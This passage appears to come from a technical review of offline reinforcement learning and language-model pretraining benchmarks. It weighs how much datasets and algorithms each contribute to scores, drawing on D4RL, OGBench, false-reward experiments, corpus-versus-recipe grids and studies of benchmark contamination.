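JumpStart is strong evidence that algorithm and dataset interact. It doesn't show that the dataset has a larger effect than the algorithm. A ranking stays the same when every score rises or falls equally, and dividing scores by the data's average return removes much of the difference between good and poor data.

The can-moving results from Mandlekar and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because they use one task and report plain success rates. These are the variance shares:

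| Algorithms included | Algorithm | Dataset | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Without CQL | 6% | 68% | 26% |

The algorithm seems to matter most when CQL is included, and the dataset seems to matter most when CQL is left out. In both cases, BCQ leads on the machine recordings and BC-RNN leads on the human ones, so we can't use the change of leader to judge whether the algorithm or the dataset matters more.

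The opposite can also happen, with a large effect of the dataset and no change in the ranking. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, compared two OGBench datasets for the same ant maze. One is the standard "navigate" dataset. The other, "stitch", requires the learner to combine parts of different episodes. They trained four goal-reaching methods with 64 settings each: QRL, which learns distances between states, CRL, and two relatives of IQL called GCIVL and GCIQL. The best success rates, in per cent, were:

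| Method | Navigate | Stitch |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 87 | 57 |
| CRL | 85 | 51 |
| GCIVL | 74 | 48 |
| GCIQL | 70 | 47 |

Every method loses at least about a third of its success, but their ranking stays the same. The dataset accounts for 86% of the variance in this table, and the interaction between dataset and method for 2%. The training procedure also differed, which may explain some of the loss. In the navigate runs, the researchers repeatedly restarted all settings from the best policy so far, while the stitch runs trained without restarts.

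The best settings carried over between datasets less reliably than the ranking of the methods did. For GCIVL, settings that worked well on one dataset tended to work well on the other (rank correlation 0.59). For GCIQL, the rank correlation was −0.12, though the change in procedure may explain that.

The ranking held when the recordings changed, but it changed with the task. When a robot arm had to move a cube, GCIVL succeeded 91% of the time and GCIQL 77%, while CRL managed 28% and QRL 18%. The ranking also changed with the step of the algorithm that extracts the policy. All the results so far use AWR, the weighted cloning that Park and colleagues advise against. With DDPG+BC on the navigate data, CRL reached 99% and GCIQL 82%, but QRL, the leader in the table, reached only 58%. The comparison wasn't even, because QRL needs an extra learned model to work with DDPG+BC, and CRL trained for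 3.5 times as many steps as it had with AWR.

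## When a benchmark score reflects the dataset instead of the learning

An offline benchmark is meant to measure how well an algorithm learns from rewards. But an algorithm can also score well by exploiting regularities that the benchmark's designers introduced when they chose whose behaviour to record, when to stop an episode and which tasks to test. One way to check for this is to retrain the algorithm with false rewards and see how much its score drops.

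### Training on false rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with five algorithms and about 16,000 training runs. They used D4RL's walking robots and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Besides the true rewards, they tried three false versions: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. These are some of the D4RL scores for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm:

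| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, medium | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19 | 86 | 67 | 67 | 42 |
| Cheetah, medium | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Cheetah, expert | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

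On the hopper's medium data, all three false versions outperformed the true rewards. The true reward is higher when the hopper stays upright and moves forward, so the negated version penalizes both. Yet the hopper stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000 with negated rewards, compared with 808 with the true rewards and 457 in the recordings.

Researchers often add up the scores on nine of these datasets (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert for each robot). Cloning scores 470 in total, ATAC with zero rewards 630, and ATAC with true rewards 759. More than half of ATAC's advantage over cloning therefore remains without any reward information. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, TD3+BC scored only 598 in total with the true rewards.

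The results on Meta-World were similar for several tasks. These are ATAC's success rates, in per cent, on goals that weren't in the training data:

| Task | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 58 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| Reach a point | 59 | 86 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| Push an object | 19 | 48 | 48 | 34 | 27 |
| Open a drawer | 88 | 72 | 35 | 41 | 69 |

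Some details of the experiment make the false rewards look better than they would in practice. Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and each version of the rewards and kept the one with the best true score, so their selection used some information about the real task. They also changed Meta-World so that an episode ends when the robot succeeds. They say that data from the original version, where every episode lasts 500 steps, generally wouldn't produce the effect.

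For the hopper and the walker, the datasets with false rewards omit the transitions in which the robot falls. Deleting these transitions changes scores even when the rewards are true. On the hopper's random data, the deletion raised ATAC's score with the true rewards from 6 to 19, close to the 23 it scored with zeros and the falls deleted. On the walker's medium data, the deletion lowered CQL's score with the true rewards from 81 to 2, so CQL's scores of 1 to 15 with false rewards are poor evidence that it depends on correct ones.

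### How staying inside the data can solve a task

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world that contains a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. A recording stops at once if the agent touches the lava, and at a time limit if the agent reaches neither. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so its recording effectively never ends.

As a simplified example, suppose a pessimistic learner plans 20 steps ahead and counts every step beyond the end of a recording as −1. The lava recording stops after 4 steps and the wandering one after 10.

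| Route | Unrecorded steps | Value with zero rewards | Value with negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the lava | 16 | −16 | −15 |
| Wander until the time limit | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Reach the key and stay | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The learner goes to the key in both cases. Negating the rewards makes the lava worth 1 and the key −1, but that difference is small compared with the penalty for running out of data. The learner in the study used a penalty that shrinks as a state-action pair appears more often, and it found the same route with all three kinds of false reward. Cloning failed because it copies recorded actions one step at a time, including those that led to the lava, regardless of whether the data continue afterwards.

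The name "survival instinct" refers to this preference for routes on which the data don't run out. Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm acts as if it were maximising the recorded rewards subject to the constraint that the policy stays among recorded state-action pairs in the long run. The data have a "positive bias" if every policy that does well on this constrained problem is also good at the real task, even when the recorded rewards are false. Li and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner finds a nearly optimal policy if the data have this bias and cover an optimal policy. They call offline learning "doubly robust" because either correct rewards or positively biased data are enough.

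The robot in the corridor is an extreme case. It turns left in every recording, so a pessimistic learner turns left whatever the rewards are. D4RL's expert datasets have much the same effect, which is why the cheetah's expert row barely changes. The hopper's medium data are instead biased by episode length. An episode ends when the hopper falls, so longer recordings score higher, almost in proportion to their length.

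### Where false rewards fail

The cheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so their length doesn't show how well it ran. With zero rewards, ATAC's total score on the cheetah's three datasets was 123, below the 146 for cloning. The medium-expert data include good and bad ways of running for 1,000 steps, and only the rewards distinguish them.

The medium-replay data show the effect of diversity because they contain more ways to stay upright, not all of them good. Negating the rewards didn't lower the hopper's score on the medium data, but lowered it by 53 points on the medium-replay data. Li and colleagues warn that broader coverage can make a learner more sensitive to wrong rewards, so a diverse dataset can hurt when good rewards aren't available. If someone added right turns to the corridor data but labelled them wrongly, the learner might start turning right.

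This counts against the advice to make data as diverse as possible, but only when the rewards are unreliable. With the true rewards, ATAC did better on the hopper's medium-replay data than on its medium data. ExORL avoided unreliable rewards by calculating the reward for every transition exactly.

To measure how much a dataset helps in this way, Li and colleagues propose a score:

estimated bias = J\* / max(J\* − J_worst, 0)

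J\* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest true return among the policies trained on the three false versions. If J\* is 100, ATAC's results give a score of about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the cheetah's medium-expert data. The hopper's expert data get an infinite score because even the worst policy's return was above 100.

The score depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On the hopper's medium data, it is 1.6 instead of 12 when calculated from CQL's results. The score also rises steeply near the top, from 12 to 100 if the worst policy improves from 91.5 to 99. The raw scores with each kind of reward are easier to interpret.

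Shin, Dragan and Brown had noticed the pattern earlier, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They wanted to test methods that learn rewards from human preferences, which requires tasks where the rewards matter, so they replaced the rewards in 17 D4RL datasets with zeros or with the dataset's average reward. On the hopper's medium data, AWR's return was 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 with the average. In the medium-sized point maze, where the recorded trajectories head for random places, the same replacement reduced AWR's return from 135 to 31.

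Only five of the 17 datasets passed the threshold of a 20% loss. But AWR becomes plain behavior cloning when all rewards are zero. Even with the true rewards, AWR earned less from the hopper's expert data (572) than from the medium data, so it can't have learned much from the expert recordings. Some of the other 12 datasets might have passed with a better algorithm.

### Other ways D4RL's design affects scores

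Even with correct rewards, much of a D4RL score can come from copying, because the walking robots' data come mostly from agents that were learning the tested task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, plain cloning scored 103 on the walker's medium-expert data, and the best of the five algorithms scored 111. Without the cloning score for comparison, 111 would look like a great success for offline reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues found in their original tests that algorithms did best on data from trained policies. They expected this because earlier researchers had mostly developed their methods on such data.

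The ant mazes were supposed to be harder to solve by copying. Fu and colleagues introduced them to test stitching, and *GoldenStart* (2026) still describes them that way. But when Park and colleagues compare earlier benchmarks with OGBench, they list the ant mazes among the tasks that don't require stitching. If they are right, a method can score well in these mazes without being able to stitch.

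Saturation makes the remaining differences hard to interpret. In *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026), a new method raises IQL's total on the nine walking-robot datasets from 692 to 757, about seven points per dataset. That gain is about as large as the gap between IQL with true rewards and ATAC without them. The new method may still learn better from rewards, but we can't tell from the total alone.

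Comparisons also go wrong when researchers mix versions of a dataset. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) combines new results with scores copied from earlier papers, and lists cloning at 29.0 on the hopper's medium data. Li and colleagues measured 53.3 on version 2 of that dataset. The lower score probably comes from version 1, and it makes every other method's lead over cloning look 24 points larger. Stating the version, as *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) does, helps readers spot such mismatches.

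In D4RL, a normalised score of 100 is an estimate of the highest possible score for the ant mazes and kitchen robot, but for the simulated hand and walking robots it is only the return of a trained policy, which other policies can exceed. Strong policies score above 130 on the hand's hammering task, so an average over all tasks can give extra weight to a task whose reference policy was weak. The scale also doesn't subtract the score a policy would get by only copying the behaviour in the dataset.

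### Do newer benchmarks fix this?

*D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch et al., 2024) offers simulations of real robots as a replacement for D4RL's saturated tasks. A four-legged robot has to walk at speeds missing from its recordings, or cross bumpy ground after learning from recordings on flat ground. A kitchen robot learns from camera images and about 20 hours of human remote control, with objects, lighting and camera angles that change between episodes. A cheap robot arm has to sort two objects into bins, using recordings that mostly complete only part of the job.

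These are some of the results without further online training:

| Task | Cloning | IQL | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at an intermediate speed | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Run faster than the recordings | 0.68 | 0.93 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Walk on bumpy ground | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Varied kitchen, expert demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Varied kitchen, unstructured play | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
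| Sort objects | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The harder tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they don't yet measure learning from rewards very well. Cloning nearly matches the best result after online training at the intermediate speed (1.02). The recordings for all three walking tasks come from agents in training, a data source that Rafailov and colleagues criticise in D4RL. Many methods score close to zero in the kitchen and sorting tasks, so the results can't separate them. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably beat cloning on realistic robot tasks, although their table shows that a method called DQL scored 0.25 on a second sorting dataset, where cloning scored 0.08.

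D5RL also makes the version problem slightly worse. In D4RL's kitchen environment, the "partial" data include complete solutions and the "mixed" data don't. D5RL swaps the two names, so scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable even when the dataset names match.

OGBench does more to prevent copying, because the recorded robots were pursuing random goals, not the test goals. The maze data consist of "navigate" recordings of long routes, "stitch" recordings that cover at most four cells, and "explore" recordings in which the robot changes direction at random every ten steps. With the navigate data for the large ant maze, Park and colleagues found that cloning reached 24% of the goals and HIQL, a hierarchical relative of IQL, reached 91%. On a nine-button puzzle, cloning succeeded 2% of the time and the best method 95%.

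A few of the datasets still favour cloning. When a four-legged robot learned from stitch data to dribble a ball in an open arena, cloning scored 24%, the highest of the six methods.

OGBench has its own bias, because its designers adjusted it to bring out differences between algorithms. This makes it useful for developing algorithms, but large gaps between methods on OGBench are weak evidence that algorithms matter in general. Small gaps on D4RL's expert data are likewise weak evidence that they don't. Omi and colleagues showed that the choice of datasets can also change which algorithm ranks first.

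More recent benchmarks fix other parts of the problem. Minari makes the D4RL tasks reproducible but uses similar kinds of recorded data. Researchers can choose how well copying the data will work in the synthetic environments from Pleiss and colleagues, but they can't use those environments to test stitching.

### Controls to report

Several cheap controls show where a score comes from, and each removes a different explanation:

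- **Plain cloning** shows what copying achieves without rewards.
- **The same algorithm with zero, random and negated rewards** shows what pessimism adds. The researcher should treat the ends of episodes in the same way in every run, and choose the settings without looking at the true score or report that they did.
- **Cloning the best episodes** uses rewards only to rank whole episodes. If it matches a more complex method, the dataset probably contains complete solutions.
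- **Results for each type of dataset** prevent an average from hiding where the gain occurs. In *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for instance, a new method is merely competitive on expert data but does better on random data.

These runs would show that ATAC gains nothing from the true rewards on the hopper's medium data, but gains 45 points over zero rewards on the cheetah's medium-expert data. Averaging the two results would suggest a moderate benefit, which neither dataset shows.

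A benchmark designer could keep only the datasets where false rewards seriously reduce performance, as Shin and colleagues did. This would better test learning from rewards, but nobody could use the remaining datasets to judge how much algorithms matter overall, because the ones where algorithms make the least difference would be gone.

### Real data are biased too

Someone who wants a working robot may not care whether it learned from the rewards. Real recordings often have the same helpful bias as the hopper data, because qualified people operate the machines, supervisors step in before an accident, and nobody keeps recording after a failure. If the data at deployment have this bias, an algorithm that exploits it is useful, and a benchmark without the bias would be less realistic.

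Researchers can also use the bias deliberately. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) combined recordings that had rewards with recordings that had none, and set the missing rewards to zero. This often worked well in simulated walking, navigation and manipulation, without a model to predict the missing rewards. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from 16 datasets and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit on nine of the 16 tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six.

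The reply justifies using the bias, but it doesn't show that the algorithm learned from rewards. This distinction matters when the data change, because a method that keeps a hopper upright because bad recordings are short may fail on a machine whose recordings are all the same length.

The bias can also work against the user. If a hospital's records show doctors undertreating one group of patients, a pessimistic learner will tend to do the same, because the data lacks examples of better treatment for that group. Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards won't easily correct such a bias, so the hospital would need records of better treatment.

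## Data and model recipes in language model pretraining

Language models allow a cleaner comparison of data and algorithms. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus (a fixed body of text). This is close to behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A training recipe covers the network's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts its weights, and settings such as the learning rate. Developers publish corpora and recipes separately, and almost any recipe can run on any corpus, so researchers can test different combinations of the two.

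The algorithm may matter less in language model pretraining than in offline reinforcement learning, which limits the comparison between them. Pretraining involves no value estimates, so extrapolation error can't cause differences between recipes. Language model recipes are also usually more alike than DQN and CQL.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

The claim that most algorithmic progress in language models is really data progress began as a judgement from experience. Its supporters point out that Qwen3 (2025) performs far better than Llama 2 (2023) with nearly the same architecture, and they credit its training text. But the two models also used different amounts of compute. In September 2026, two researchers controlled for compute in the grid of recipes and corpora mentioned earlier.

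The researchers chose one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is a selection from a crawl of the whole web, made with much more sophisticated filters.

The researchers used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). For each combination and budget, they trained models with different numbers of parameters and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from the same corpus. All models used the same tokenizer and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

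Prediction error, or loss, can't be used to compare corpora, because easy text gives a low loss even when the model has learned little. The researchers therefore scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newest corpus had a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, which means it needed a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. The newest recipe had a multiplier of 3.7 over the oldest. Multipliers compound, so it is fairer to compare the gains in doublings. The corpora improved by about 3.6 doublings and the recipes by 1.9, which makes the gain from data 1.9 times as large. The researchers describe it as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two multipliers.

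### Do the two gains multiply?

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement hardly depend on each other. They took the OLMES scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and predicted each from an average effect for its recipe and one for its corpus. These effects explained 88% of the variance, far more than the 25% or so expected from random scores when 12 adjustable effects are fitted to 48 independent differences. The remaining 12% is a mix of noise and interaction between recipe and corpus.

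The compute multipliers give a less tidy picture:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Corpus only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.88 | 44 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

Someone who already has one improvement therefore gains much less from the other than the separate figures suggest. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because the error range for the joint gain (one standard deviation either way) is about 11 to 20, while the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26.

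The 88% and the shortfall are compatible because they use different scales. Suppose every doubling of compute added 2 points to the score. A recipe that added 4 points would have a multiplier of 4, and a corpus that added 6 points would have a multiplier of 8. Together they would add 10 points, for a multiplier of 32. The multipliers multiply like this only if a doubling adds the same number of points for every combination. If scores rise faster with compute for the newest pair, the same lead in points is worth fewer doublings. The newest recipe and corpus may also overlap in what they improve. That pair is one cell out of 49, so it has little influence on the 88%, although it matters most for the history.

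The order of the changes affects the credit but not the winner. If the corpus changes first, it gets its full factor of 12 and the recipe adds only 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it gets 3.7 and the corpus adds about 4. On a logarithmic scale, the Shapley calculation gives data a factor of about 7 and the recipe about 2.1, or 72% of the combined gain for data. (This assumes that both separate gains start from the 2019 pair.)

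### What small runs leave out

Training a model with 10¹⁹ FLOPs at the usual 20 tokens per parameter uses only about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more than that, so the grid mainly compares the quality of the corpora. A much larger run would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, which might increase the advantage of the newer, larger corpora.

The researchers also did only limited tuning, mainly of the peak learning rate. For most recipes, they searched for the best value at five combinations of model size and amount of text, then used a formula to predict it for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used the values its developers had published for small models. They warn that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars. For example, the GPT-NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at the smaller compute budgets but fell behind at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, although it was better at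 predicting held-out text. They suspect that noise in the benchmark scores explains the reversal.

Among the corpora, the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile is more diverse by almost any measure, since it combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings. But little of that variety covers what the test requires, which is answering everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal or programming knowledge. The multipliers for the Pile and GPT-NeoX are less certain because they are extrapolated.

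The researchers caution against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think it mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research has gone into preventing this. These problems are rare in small runs. If an old recipe can't complete a large run, no finite compute multiplier can describe the benefit of a new one that does.

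The grid also leaves out better tokenizers and techniques for processing long texts on the model side, and text written by paid experts or generated by other models on the data side. Most of the newer corpora are selections from the same web crawl, which limits how much developers can improve them.

### Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

An earlier statistical study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing algorithmic innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

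Most individual changes, such as a better optimiser or a new way of encoding word order, gave less than a factor of two. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time, with the Transformer. Together, the changes gave a factor of 7.9, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7. This shortfall is almost as large as the one in the grid, so overlapping gains may be common even among changes of the same kind.

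The Transformer's advantage increased with scale. The full set of changes was worth a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer was worth a factor of 352. They attribute another factor of 3.7 to the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

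The recipe's factor of 3.7 in the grid includes neither the Transformer nor the 2022 discovery. The grid starts with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so the largest algorithmic change came earlier. The researchers also found the best model size for every recipe, which gave GPT-2 the benefit of the 2022 discovery. That discovery is hard to classify as a change in data or algorithm, because it changes how much text a model reads without changing the text or the architecture.

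The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget is about five orders of magnitude beyond the range of the LSTM runs. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. They estimate from other studies that data contributed a factor of three or less, but they call this figure highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. They add that newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect, citing the grid.

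The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides more evidence about recipes. Entrants train a small model to a fixed loss on a fixed corpus as fast as possible, and each record comes with its code and training log. When the records are classified by their main innovation, architecture accounts for the largest share of the improvement. Efficiency has risen about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2, faster than the 1.24-fold for recipes in the grid. But entrants tune their methods to one target and one model size, and some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Because the corpus is fixed, the results can be used to compare architecture with the optimiser but not with data.

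*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by Steven Byrnes, gives a rough estimate of how much better data and better algorithms have each reduced training costs. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction by a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes suggests that this might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. Data is the largest single factor, but algorithms and code together account for a factor of 12.5. He offers these figures only as a plausibility check.

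In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers both data and scale-dependent algorithms as explanations for the speed of progress. His best guess is that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms don't look that different.

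Ho thinks the case for data is strongest for synthetic text and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. But he isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

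The statistical study that Gundlach and colleagues started from implies progress of about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 500-fold over six years. The grid's joint 15-fold gain is about 43% of that on a logarithmic scale. So even if data accounts for most of the gain within the grid, it may not account for most of the measured progress, although the 500-fold estimate may be too high.

### One recipe and many corpora

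Other experiments hold the recipe fixed and change only the text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a contest of this kind, modelled on an earlier one for image datasets. Entrants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a standard model on it with prescribed settings, and test the model on 53 tasks.

The organisers ran 416 experiments to find a good baseline. The best filter was a simple classifier that scores each document by its resemblance to examples of good text, and its success depended heavily on the choice of examples. Each run below trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring 10% of the pool. The core score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, guessing gives a score of 25.

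| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's sources | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The best filter beat the worst by 6.3 points. Models trained in the same way on four well-known public corpora differed by only 2.7 points. DCLM-Baseline, a corpus made with the best filter, produced a model that scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute.

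Adding books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code to C4, an older web corpus, raised the core score by 2.2 points, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.2. Whether a new source helps therefore depends on what the corpus already contains.

Li, Fang and colleagues also tested whether small runs can identify good corpora. Across ten ways of selecting text, the scores of 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 400-million-parameter models and 0.98 with those of 3-billion-parameter models. This makes the grid's comparison of corpora more credible, at least up to 7 billion parameters. It doesn't make the comparison between corpora and recipes more credible, because the contest used only one recipe and so didn't test how much a better one would add.

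Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed both the corpus and the architecture, but asked a narrower question. They wanted to know what determines a model's loss on a test task once its loss on ordinary text is known. During training, both losses fall together and trace out a curve:

test loss ≈ K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ set the curve's shape. The researchers used more than 6,000 saved models and found that changing the corpus moved models to a different curve, while changing the architecture, model size or optimiser settings had little effect on which curve they followed.

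The study also compared Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model. The models below had about 420 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. The figures are losses on the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Corpus | Architecture | MMLU | PIQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| | Llama | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
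| The Pile | Mamba | 4.51 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| | Llama | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| | Llama | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |

The corpus accounts for 98% of the variance in the averages, and the architecture for less than 1%. Architecture can still matter, because a curve relating two losses doesn't show how much compute a model needs to reach a given point on it. If a new architecture reached the same text loss with a tenth of the compute, its models would lie on the same curve, and the curve wouldn't show the improvement. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the corpus for performance on the tasks they care about and the architecture for efficiency.

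The table also shows that the better corpus depends on the test. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, score far higher than those trained on C4 on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. Models trained on C4 score higher on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. For Mamba, MMLU alone accounts for two-thirds of FineWeb-Edu's average lead over C4.

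### Better text or text closer to the test

Part of the advantage of newer corpora may come from having more text that resembles the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined this in 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or using benchmark results to choose the mix of text.

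With equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterward, newer and older models did not differ significantly.

Memorised test questions probably don't explain the newer models' original lead. These models had no advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual form, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. A large advantage appeared when the same questions were rewritten with lettered options, as in MMLU, and the advantage on MMLU disappeared when its lettered options were removed. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily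 know more.

This counts against the data-first reading of the grid, since OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point about DCLM-Baseline, whose filter selects text resembling a popular set of instructions and answers. Li, Fang and colleagues had checked for leaked questions and found that removing them didn't lower the scores, but training can include the same type of question without including the test questions themselves. Giving all 49 models in the grid the same extra training before scoring them would show how much of the factor of 12 remains.

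After the extra training, neither the newer models' recipes nor their newer text gave them a clear lead, so the adjustment doesn't show that better algorithms explain the original gains. Measured progress in performance per unit of compute shrank to about a sixth of its unadjusted size. That figure may understate real progress, because developers of recent models often train a small model on more text than is compute-efficient to make it cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute but is far more expensive to run.

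Preparing models equally for a benchmark requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a substitute that starts from a single example and then applies reinforcement learning to the remaining questions. Two mathematics benchmarks had ranked models differently, but their rankings became much more similar after this procedure. Part of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from how familiar each model is with the format.

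*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures what happens when developers aim for the test deliberately. The method ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10%. To avoid leaks, the researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions when targeting the ten standard tests they would score on. Compared with strong existing filters, the method gave compute multipliers of 1.8 to 2.8, and compared with no filter, 4.7. These are the average accuracies of models with 7 billion parameters:

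| How the text was chosen | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

With the same recipe and the same amount of text, the corpus that ranks first on the standard tests ranks last on the others. Choosing text for a single test has a stronger effect. Text chosen for HellaSwag gave a score of 61.5 on HellaSwag but 28.7 on MMLU, which is close to guessing, while text chosen for MMLU gave 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU. A corpus's compute multiplier therefore depends on the tests used to measure it. On one pool of text, the multiplier for filtered over unfiltered text ranged from 10.4 on a set of school science questions to 1.8 on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

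Using a greater variety of benchmarks to choose text did help when the researchers weren't targeting the ten standard tests used for the final evaluation. Performance on those tests stayed flat as they matched text to the first five of 39 other benchmarks, then rose steadily as they added more.

The same experiments bear on whether the grid's result would hold for larger models. Small models did best with only the top 3% of the text, while at 10²³ FLOPs the researchers' fitted curves favour the top 30%. They summarise the trend as

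best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × (training FLOPs)^0.25

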